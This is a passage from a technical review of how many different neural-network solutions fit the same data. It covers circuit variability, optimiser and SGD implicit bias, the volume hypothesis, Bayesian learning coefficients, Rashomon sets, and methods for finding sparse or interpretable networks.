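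Testing a circuit on its own shows that it is sufficient for the task, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues also checked whether changing a neuron had the effect predicted by the proposed algorithm, a stricter test similar to the interchange intervention. They considered only two candidate algorithms, but found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had far more explanations, while networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer.

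In larger models, researchers cannot list every circuit, so they use search methods that remove connections that have little effect on the output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied one such method to five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving D after "A B C D … A B C". They ran the search separately for common and rare tokens, several times each, and obtained 75 circuits.

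The circuits found with common and rare tokens had different connections, but these differences came mostly from the search. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, and circuits found with one kind of token worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis instead of the tokens, and its result was less reassuring. It searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the two-name task, using thousands of combinations of settings that published work had used. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion, supported by 41% of the circuits, was that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. The second most common, supported by 28%, was that a few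 components, mainly in late layers, produce it.

Mahale's circuits also got different examples right. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, so they were not interchangeable. This is weaker evidence that they work differently, because many of the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, and even two accurate circuits can have a kappa near zero if they make their few mistakes on different examples. The study covers one model and one task.

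*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reduces one source of variation, the choice of examples. Its method runs a search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that the search selects consistently. With high statistical confidence, these components stay the same when up to a certain number of examples are added, removed or replaced. For example, if each subset leaves out 90% of the examples on average and a component must appear in more than 90% of the runs, the guarantee covers four such changes. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate, but the guarantee does not cover changes to the search method or to the settings that Mahale varied.

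To show that two networks differ, researchers need to apply the same procedure to both and know how much its results vary on a single network. He and colleagues came close to doing this. In each of five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed, they tested all 10,296 pairs of heads, and exactly one pair passed the 90% threshold. The models differ in which layers contain that pair and in how often it succeeds, and an incomplete search can't explain these differences.

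## Which of the good solutions does ordinary training find?

Nearly all the networks compared so far came from ordinary training, which tends to reach some good solutions rather than others even when no one specifies a preference. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. It can help or hinder the search for a particular solution, so anyone who wants one needs to know which solutions training favors.

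### Noise favours flat regions

Calculating the exact gradient takes a pass through all the training data, so engineers usually estimate it from a small random batch at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The estimates are noisy, so the weights keep jittering even on the floor of a valley.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use a small model to show that this jitter can move a network along a valley whose floor is perfectly level. The model has two weights, x and y, and the loss

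½ g(y) x².

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the floor runs along the y axis. The function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, which varies from place to place. Random noise of strength T, the temperature, moves both weights. If y changes slowly, x fluctuates around zero with variance T/g(y), so x moves less where the curvature is high. The loss changes with y at the rate ½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes. Since x² averages T/g(y), the average force on y is

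−½ T g′(y)/g(y).

A loss of ½ T ln g(y) would produce the same force, which pushes y towards lower curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues give T ln g(y) instead, which changes the force's size but not its direction. Physicists call this force entropic because it comes from random motion, and it disappears when T is zero.

In the long run, y spends time at each place in proportion to 1/√g(y). Where the curvature is four times as high, y spends half as much time. A deep network has many curved directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature quadruples in ten directions, the time falls to about a thousandth of its original value, and if it quadruples in 100, to about 10^−30.

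Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, connecting pairs of networks with AutoNEB paths. The loss was often lower along a path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, moving each network back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. The model predicts this because the temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

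Without the repeated correction, SGD left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows that there is a force along the path, but not that ordinary training would return to the same minimum. AutoNEB might also find unusually sharp paths, though the curvature rose similarly on straight lines between networks that shared their early training.

If an engineer gradually moves a network through a connected region towards a preferable solution where the curvature is higher, SGD will tend to undo the progress. Larger batches or a lower learning rate should weaken this effect.

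Curvature alone can't determine how well a network predicts new data, although many researchers think flat minima do better than sharp ones. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is the input itself. The loss is (ab − 1)², and at a perfect solution the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 0.25), even though both networks compute the same function. Di Carlo and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that curvature still determines where noisy training goes.

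### Different optimisers reach different solutions

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that all weights move at similar speeds. In the two-weight network, ordinary gradient descent from zero moves b twice as far as a and reaches (0.4, 0.8). Adam cancels this factor of two, so the weights stay equal and end near (0.667, 0.667). Of all the perfect solutions, this one has the smallest maximum weight.

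AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay, can settle only where the gradient-based update to each weight balances the decay. The update is at most about 1 in size, and the decay is the weight times the decay strength, so no weight can settle at a size above about 1 divided by the decay strength. For a strength of 0.1, the limit is about 10.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update about equally strong in all directions. It limits the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. Matrices with the same largest entry can have different operator norms. For example, a two-by-two matrix of ones has an operator norm of 2, because it turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 2), while the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere leaves every input unchanged and has an operator norm of 1.

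Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that the perfect solutions within each optimiser's limit are connected for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, if that layer is wide enough. For Muon, the proof requires a width of four times the number of ways a neuron can be active on some training examples and inactive on the rest. With 100 examples in general position, that is about 800 neurons for two inputs and 15 trillion for ten.

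In these wide networks, the AdamW and Muon regions may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the strength of the decay. Even when separate, they belong to one larger connected set of perfect solutions. In narrow networks, the two regions may not be connected in this way. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset and a network with two hidden neurons where every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½.

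They also trained versions of GPT-2 with 30 million and 50 million weights on five collections of text. They compared the weight matrices using their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 3 for singular values of 1, 1 and 1, but about 1.2 for 3, 1 and 1. In one layer the stable rank was 61 with AdamW and 140 with Muon, so AdamW had concentrated the matrix's effect in fewer directions.

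After aligning the two networks, Zhang and colleagues found a path with one bend between them. At the points they reported, the stable rank rose steadily from 61 to 140 while the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The path passes through networks of nearly equal loss that neither optimiser would normally produce. On text from a different source, some of these networks also had a lower loss than a weighted average of the two original networks' losses, though this doesn't show that they did better than the better of the two.

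Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they find, instead of judging them only by speed. One of their examples is Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. Networks trained with Shampoo kept more of their performance on the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW from the same initial weights. Hidden-neuron responses in the Shampoo networks also occupied fewer dimensions, which the researchers think reduces interference between tasks.

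Their other example favours sparse solutions. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's size, so small weights hardly move unless they are needed to reduce the loss. In the two-weight network, with a power of 1, small steps and both weights starting at 0.01, the weight b grows faster because its gradient is larger. As b grows, its updates grow too.

| Update rule | Start | Solution reached | Property |
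|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | Smallest sum of squares |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.667) | Smallest largest weight |
| Updates multiplied by the weight's size | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.098, 0.951) | One weight close to zero |

All three solutions have zero loss. The third rule comes closer to the sparse solution (0, 1) if the weights start smaller, but training then takes longer because the first updates are tiny. Pascanu and colleagues accept slower training to get a preferred solution.

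Pascanu and colleagues concede that changing how a network's weights are represented can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. The sparse rule comes from such a method, Powerpropagation. But for a large model that is already trained, changing the optimiser is often easier than changing the architecture. They describe their examples as similar to thought experiments and don't establish how well the approach works in large models.

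### Do good solutions simply take up more room?

Perhaps the choice of optimiser matters less than the number of weight settings that give each solution. If 90% of the weight settings that fit the training data compute the same function, a method that picks among them at random will find that function nine times out of ten. According to the volume hypothesis, networks predict new data well mainly because solutions that predict well fill much more of weight space than solutions that don't.

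Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this with a method called guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With very few training examples, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. The method quickly becomes impractical with more examples. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples from two classes would take about four billion guesses.

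In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to the architecture. They gave untrained networks random weights and measured the complexity of the networks' outputs across a grid of inputs. ReLU networks almost always computed simple, smoothly varying functions, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with other activation functions, such as tanh and sine, computed much more complex functions when they were deep or had large weights.

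On this view, random guessing works because nearly every ReLU network computes a simple function, and a simple function that fits the training data often fits new data too. To test this, Teney and colleagues built an architecture without a preference for simple functions, and random guessing no longer found solutions that did well on new data.

The architecture's bias can also affect which perfect fit gradient descent finds, and a bias toward simplicity doesn't always help. On a modular arithmetic task whose correct answer varies rapidly, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded once Teney and colleagues had tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

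Gradient descent itself also seems to influence which solution training finds. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that Chiang and colleagues started SGD from unsuitable weights, which made it look worse than it is. With better initial weights, SGD improved as the networks became wider, but random sampling hardly did.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Random sampling from the settings that fit the training data perfectly would almost certainly give the most common test accuracy among them. The table compares that accuracy with the test accuracy from gradient descent for the simplest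 of their three architectures.

| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between random sampling and gradient descent generally narrowed as the data grew, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more when there are more data. The evidence for this is mixed. On the digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 images, the gap was still between 5 and 14 percentage points in all three architectures.

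*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth but holds for networks that are deep relative to their width.

Guess and check is impractical for larger networks, but researchers can estimate the volume of the region around a network that training has already found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, changed a trained network's weights in many random directions and measured how far they could go in each before its predictions changed by more than a small amount. They used these distances to estimate the chance that random initial weights would fall in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimated a chance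 of about one in 10^360,000,000.

Such numbers are useful mainly for comparisons. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and the other with an extra loss term that made it do badly on certain held-out images. Both fitted the training data, but the region around the second was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The evidence is limited because the estimates tend to be far too low, by an unknown amount. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that the volume around a single minimum isn't decisive, since many small regions with similar behaviour can add up to a large volume.

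### What would a Bayesian learner choose?

In the examples so far, volume decided between solutions that fit equally well. Bayesian statistics gives a precise rule for weighing volume against small differences in loss. A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every weight setting, called the prior. It multiplies each probability by the probability that the network with those weights gives to the training data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new probabilities are called the posterior. With n training examples, the posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For large n, this is approximately

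F = nL + λ ln n.

Here L is the lowest average loss per example in the region. The volume of settings whose loss is within c of L is roughly proportional to c^λ, so the local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly that volume shrinks as c decreases. In the two-weight network, these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is ½. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in two dimensions has a λ of 1. In general, flat directions reduce λ.

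The second term of the formula follows from this definition. With n examples, an excess loss of more than about 1/n makes the data noticeably less probable. The settings below this threshold have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.099 and a λ of 100. The table gives their free energies, and the learner favors the solution with the lower free energy.

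| Training examples | Simpler solution | More complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 445 | 790 |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 11,051 |
| 670,000 | 67,671 | 67,672 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 100,382 |

The simpler solution is more probable until there are about 670,000 examples, even though its loss is higher. With 100,000 examples, it is more than 10^206 times as probable as the more complex one. The change is abrupt, and 5,000 examples past the crossing point, the more complex solution is about 100 times as probable as the simpler one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps as phase transitions and predicts that they dominate Bayesian learning in neural networks. The crossing point would differ slightly under the full formula in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), which has additional smaller terms.

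If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner's preference between them depends only on λ. With 1,000 examples and λ values of 50 and 100, the learner favours the simpler one by 1,000^50, or 10^150, to one. It can therefore strongly prefer one network over another that an engineer would consider equally good. But it wouldn't necessarily prefer a sparse or interpretable network because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, "simpler" here means a smaller λ, not fewer weights.

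According to the same work, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly apply to SGD. A Bayesian learner weighs all regions at once, but a training run follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy. With suitable random noise added to every step, gradient descent eventually samples from the posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long.

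Gradient descent doesn't match the posterior even within a single bowl-shaped valley. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 4 in another. With plenty of data, the posterior is twice as wide in the flatter direction. If many runs of gradient descent start from evenly spread points, their spread shrinks by e^(−t) in the flatter direction and e^(−4t) in the steeper one, where t is the training time. At t = 2, the runs are spread about 400 times as widely in the flatter direction. Scherlis and Belrose therefore reject the claim that training samples from the posterior. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending in a particular valley is proportional to the valley's total prior probability, however the runs are distributed within it.

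### How much do the initial weights matter?

If training moves to a nearby solution, the starting point should have a lasting effect. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this by multiplying the random initial weights of a nine-layer ResNet by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and training it on CIFAR-10. With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this difference.

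The initial scale affected the outcome much less with other training methods. The table gives the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy across initial scales with a batch size of 128.

| Training method | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
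| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Standard well-tuned SGD | 0.0 |

The standard method combined a high learning rate with momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images. It gave the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

The network with the loss (ab − 1)² shows how training can preserve or erase the effect of its starting point. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b², so it takes (a, b) from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), but from (2, 0.1) to about (2.06, 0.49), however long it runs. Weight decay steadily shrinks a² − b², so the starting point gradually stops mattering. The noise and finite step size of SGD also change a² − b². Das and colleagues estimate that this effect grows with the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size, so it is tiny at low learning rates. That would explain why thousands of extra passes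 made so little difference.

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from training, not from the random initial network. Their results show that the architecture alone doesn't determine how well a network that fits its training data perfectly will predict new data. But they varied only the scale of the initial weights, in one family of architectures and on one dataset, so the results don't rule out a large role for the architecture.

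Even when standard training removes the effect of the initial scale, the seed still affects which images a network gets wrong.

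## Must a solution with a wanted property exist, and how can it be found?

Ordinary training reaches some accurate solutions far more often than others, and it may rarely reach one with the property an engineer wants. Another method might find such a solution if it exists, but if none exists, pushing for the property will reduce accuracy. For noisy tabular data, there is a good argument that simple and accurate models usually exist, but it depends on conditions that deep networks may not meet.

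### If many models are good, is one of them simple?

Semenova and colleagues consider a class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. For example, the complex class might be all decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and the simple class the trees with only a few questions. Their argument requires every complex model to have a simple model whose outputs differ from its own by at most a small distance δ. It also requires the loss to change smoothly, so that a difference of δ in the outputs changes the loss by at most Kδ, where K is a constant.

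If the best complex model has a loss of L*, its simple neighbour has a loss of at most L* + Kδ, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if Kδ is no larger than the tolerance ε. The size of the set affects how many good simple models there are. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, picture the set filled with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains the simple neighbour of the model at its centre, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

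The two-weight network fully meets the first condition, because any network (a, b) computes the same function as (0, b + a/2), which has at most one nonzero weight.

Semenova and colleagues also give a version that treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones instead of relying on closeness. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good and 526 of the 100,000 are simple, the chance that none of the simple models is good is only about 0.5%.

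They call this example artificial, and real ratios are far smaller than 1%. On 38 tabular datasets, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees with up to seven questions in a row, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The ratios they describe as large were around 10^−37 percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 simple trees to have a 99% chance of including a good one. But *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of only about 8 × 10^18 trees with up to four questions in a row about 20 features. The closeness condition must therefore be the main reason simple trees often do well, since chance can't explain it.

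Simple models often do well on such data. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five common methods, some simple and some complex, reached training accuracies within about 5 percentage points of one another. Rudin and colleagues describe a dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, with 23 facts about each borrower's credit history. FICO released it for a competition to explain complex models, because the organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults with 72.2% accuracy on test data. A single decision tree with seven end points, which took 8.1 seconds to find, reached about 72%.

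### From noisy labels to simple models

Why should so many models be good on data like these? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the cause to noise in the labels, which are the answers a model learns to predict. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no one could foresee, so even the best model is often wrong. They describe a path of four steps from noise to simple models:

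1. Noise makes each model's measured error less certain. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, it is wrong in 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Greater variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. The analyst notices this gap and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell.
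4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, as the researchers confirmed on 19 datasets. An even simpler model may therefore also be good.

Noise also seems to enlarge the set when the model class stays the same. For trees of depth four on 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average as the researchers flipped more of the labels, up to 25%. They acknowledge that this link rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

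The third step limits what the argument can show. The simple model matches the complex one because the data are too few and too noisy to support a more accurate model. With much more data, the complex model might be more accurate.

Rudin and colleagues also point out that the Rashomon set can be tiny if the labels come from a complicated function without noise. But the set can also be large when there is little noise. For example, handwritten digits have almost no label noise, yet nearly any method works because the ten classes are so far apart.

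### Does the argument carry over to deep networks?

Nobody can measure the ratio for deep networks. Semenova and colleagues estimated it by sampling 250,000 decision trees for each split of a dataset, but sampling random weights almost never produces a good deep network. They also warn that redundant parameters can inflate or deflate the ratio, and that the trees they used to represent all the other model types may not suit images.

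They do suggest that similar performance from very different methods is an indirect sign of a large set. None of their 38 datasets combined a large ratio with clear differences between methods. For images and text, however, Rudin and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers are the clear choice because they exploit the structure of the data. This suggests that good models are rare among all models of images and text, though they could still be common among transformers.

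Noise also seems less likely to push developers of deep networks toward simpler models. Image recognition and coding tasks have little noise, because a photograph nearly determines what it shows and a program either passes its tests or fails. Text is less clear-cut, because the next word is often unpredictable. But the gap between training and test performance shrinks as the data grow, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. Larger models keep predicting better, so developers don't have to choose a simpler class of models.

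The closeness condition is also harder to meet with many inputs. Semenova and colleagues list a result on approximating a smooth function of d inputs by N constant pieces, as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is 1,024 times as many for ten inputs, and for a small image the number is impossibly large, as in Baturin's bound on loss barriers. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so a much smaller number of pieces may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

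### Can counting dimensions show that a solution exists?

A geometric version of the argument doesn't need noise. Cooper proved that the networks that fit the training data perfectly typically form a surface in weight space. If the interpretable networks also form a surface, any point where the two surfaces cross is a network with both properties. For example, the networks in which a particular neuron's outgoing weights are all zero form a flat surface, and deleting that neuron from any of them doesn't change the network's output.

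If a network has a million weights and must fit 50,000 numbers, the set of weight values that fit them perfectly typically has 950,000 dimensions. Setting a weight to zero adds an equation and so removes a dimension. By this count, up to 950,000 weights could be zero in a network that still fits the data perfectly.

The count makes a crossing plausible but doesn't prove that there is one, because surfaces can miss each other. The network 3 ReLU(2x) + 4 ReLU(−x) from earlier is a small counterexample. It has four weights and must output 6 at x = 1 and 4 at x = −1. These two constraints leave a two-dimensional surface of solutions, so by the count two weights could be zero. But none can be, because the network needs one neuron that responds to positive inputs and another that responds to negative inputs, and setting any weight to zero makes one of them contribute nothing. Moving along the surface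 only rescales the neurons and doesn't change the function.

A real network has more chances of a crossing, because there are about 10^86,000 ways to choose which 50,000 of a million weights to keep. Allowing a tolerance on the loss also thickens the surface, so a near miss counts as a crossing. But having so many choices makes a crossing harder to find. A network on the surface could also fit the training data but fail on new data. Sparsity is easy to write as equations that set weights to zero, but nobody has an equation for interpretability.

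### Training many networks and keeping the best

The simplest way to search is to train networks with different seeds, reject those whose loss is too high, and keep the one that does best on the secondary criterion. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, retraining and rejecting is the most common way to approximate a Rashomon set.

If the property is normally distributed across runs, the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations better, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A network at least five standard deviations better than the mean appears about once in 3.5 million runs.

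This method works well when the wanted property is fairly common. In He and colleagues' study, a third of the recurrent networks had the smallest circuit, so ten runs would include at least one of these 98% of the time. The method works less well when the goal is far from the average. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s classified 19.7% of pixelated images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 100 would reach about 26%. The BiT networks, trained on far more photographs, averaged 55.5%.

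For small decision trees, algorithms can list the whole Rashomon set, so researchers can check how much of it retraining misses. Heile and colleagues report that training repeatedly on random resamples of the data misses many good trees. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, considers every first question and quickly builds a reasonably good tree after each one. If that tree is too poor to belong to the set, the algorithm drops the question. Otherwise it repeats the process on each branch. The quick trees aren't always the best possible, so PRAXIS can miss members of the set, but in tests it usually recovered almost all of them.

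With such a list, an engineer can check every tree and pick the best by any criterion. No comparable method exists for deep networks. An algorithm can improve each branch of a tree on its own because the branches handle separate groups of cases, but in a deep network nearly every weight affects nearly every prediction.

### Penalties and constraints

Instead of waiting for the property to appear by chance, an engineer can train for it. The first section described one way, which is to minimise L + λP, where P is low for networks with the wanted property. Another is to minimise P subject to

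L ≤ L* + ε,

which states the goal directly as the best network in the Rashomon set.

A network that minimises L + λP also solves the constrained problem for some tolerance. Any network with a lower P must have a higher loss, because otherwise its total would be lower. In the two-weight network, with the sum of absolute values as P, a penalty strength of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.01 both give (0, 0.95).

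The reverse isn't always true. Suppose there are only three networks.

| Network | Loss above the minimum | P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.01 | 6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the solution to the constrained problem is B. But B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 0.0025, and a lower total than C only if λ is below about 0.0017. No λ meets both conditions, so an engineer who tried many penalty strengths would find only A and C, and might conclude that the property requires a loss 0.02 above the minimum.

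In deep networks, L* is unknown, so engineers have to use the loss of a good reference network instead. P must also change gradually with the weights. A failed search doesn't show that no good solution exists.

### Moving along flat directions

A search can also start from a trained network and change it gradually while keeping the loss low. Near a minimum, a step of length t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ct². A tolerance of ε therefore allows a step of

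t = √(2ε/c).

For ε = 0.01, the longest step is 0.014 in a direction with curvature 100, and 4.5 in a direction with curvature 0.001. Most directions in a large network are nearly flat, so there seems to be plenty of room to move.

To use this room to move, the engineer finds the direction in which the property improves fastest and removes the part of it along which the loss rises steeply. In the two-weight network, the sum of absolute values at (0.4, 0.8) falls fastest in the direction (−1, −1). The loss is steep only along (1, 2), and removing that part leaves (−0.4, 0.2). Adding this step to the weights gives the sparse solution (0, 1), and the loss stays at zero throughout the step.

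In a deep network the valley bends, so the formula holds only for short steps. In the earlier network with the loss (ab − 1)², the direction (1, −1) has zero curvature at (1, 1), so the formula sets no limit on the step. But adding t to a and subtracting it from b raises the loss to t⁴, which exceeds 0.01 once t is above about 0.32. The engineer therefore has to take many small steps and train briefly between them to return to the valley floor. Di Carlo and colleagues found that noisy training also tends to push the network back towards regions of lower curvature.

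Many flat directions are also useless for this purpose, because they only rescale neurons or make the network worse on new data.

### Sampling around a trained network

Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, avoid further training. They take a trained network and either switch off random neurons (dropout) or multiply the weights by random numbers close to 1. They then keep the altered networks whose loss is still low enough.

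The simplest case of the theory is a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised inputs. Switching off some weights raises the squared error by the sum of those weights' squares. If each weight has a probability p of being switched off and all the squared weights add up to at most M, the average rise is at most pM, so the chance that the rise exceeds ε is at most pM/ε. With M = 1, p = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, at least 90% of the altered models stay in the set. For deep networks the bound is much looser, so one has to measure the loss.

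They tested the method on six tabular datasets from finance and medicine, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Switching off up to 20% of the neurons changed accuracy by no more than 1%. Producing each network by random multiplication was 29 to 306 times as fast as training a new one. At the same tolerance, the altered networks usually disagreed with one another more than retrained networks did.

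A third method, adversarial weight perturbation, found still more disagreement. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to push the prediction for one example towards each possible class, while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. It was over 1,000 times slower than random multiplication on the four datasets where their speeds were compared.

Hsu and colleagues sampled networks to measure disagreement, but an engineer could also search the samples for a network with a particular property. The main limitation is that all the samples lie close to one trained network, so in very large networks the method may find less variety than retraining does. Hsu and colleagues suggest training a few networks from different seeds and sampling around each.

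### Describing all the good last layers

The last layer of a deep network can be simple enough to describe its Rashomon set almost completely. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples, called prototypes. Such a network might recognise a bird partly because its beak resembles a prototype beak. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

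Donnelly and colleagues train the network once, then hold everything fixed except the last layer. The loss as a function of these remaining weights is a single bowl, so gradient descent can find the best weights, w*. Near them, the good last layers approximately fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball given by

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2ε,

where H is the Hessian. The longest step in any direction follows the same formula as for flat directions. They also let each prototype count only towards its own class. With 200 classes and ten prototypes for each, this reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000, and the number of entries in the Hessian from 160 billion to 4 million.

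Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. The models that meet this condition lie on a flat surface, and if that surface doesn't meet the ellipsoid, the prototype can't be removed within the loss tolerance. Suppose two prototypes both have a weight of 1 and often respond to the same images, so that changing their weights by u and v raises the loss by ½(u² + 1.8uv + v²). Removing the first without changing the second raises the loss by 0.5. If the second's weight is also increased to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. If the prototypes overlap less, with uv in place of 1.8uv, removing either one raises the loss by at least 0.375, so neither can be removed within that tolerance.

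In 18 combinations of dataset and network design, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes, and each removal then took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy held steady as the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes. Deleting prototypes and retraining the rest of the last layer also preserved accuracy, but took much longer.

They then trained a bird classifier on photographs with added coloured squares that gave away the species. They asked 31 people without special training to find and remove the prototypes that relied on the squares, and each person removed about 81 on average. The table compares four ways of carrying out these removals.

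| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy in percentage points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the ellipsoid | 2.1 | −0.5 (0.7) |
| Set the weights to zero and change nothing else | 0.0 | −6.4 (2.9) |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 (0.6) |
| Retrain with extra loss terms (ProtoPDebug) | 93.7 | +0.8 (10.4) |

The penalty preserved accuracy almost as well as the ellipsoid, but Donnelly and colleagues found that prototypes it is meant to remove can keep some influence. A constraint guarantees that their weights are zero.

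In a network that classifies skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues identified ten of 21 prototypes as irrelevant or redundant. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their method indicated that the tenth was essential, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. This is good evidence that the method can identify which changes preserve accuracy.

The result applies only to the features the rest of the network has already learned. A network trained differently might not need the tenth prototype. The earlier layers also remain as hard to interpret as before, so the user can see which prototypes a decision depends on but not how the network judges similarity.

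### Cost, coverage and luck

The methods differ in cost and in how much a failed search reveals.

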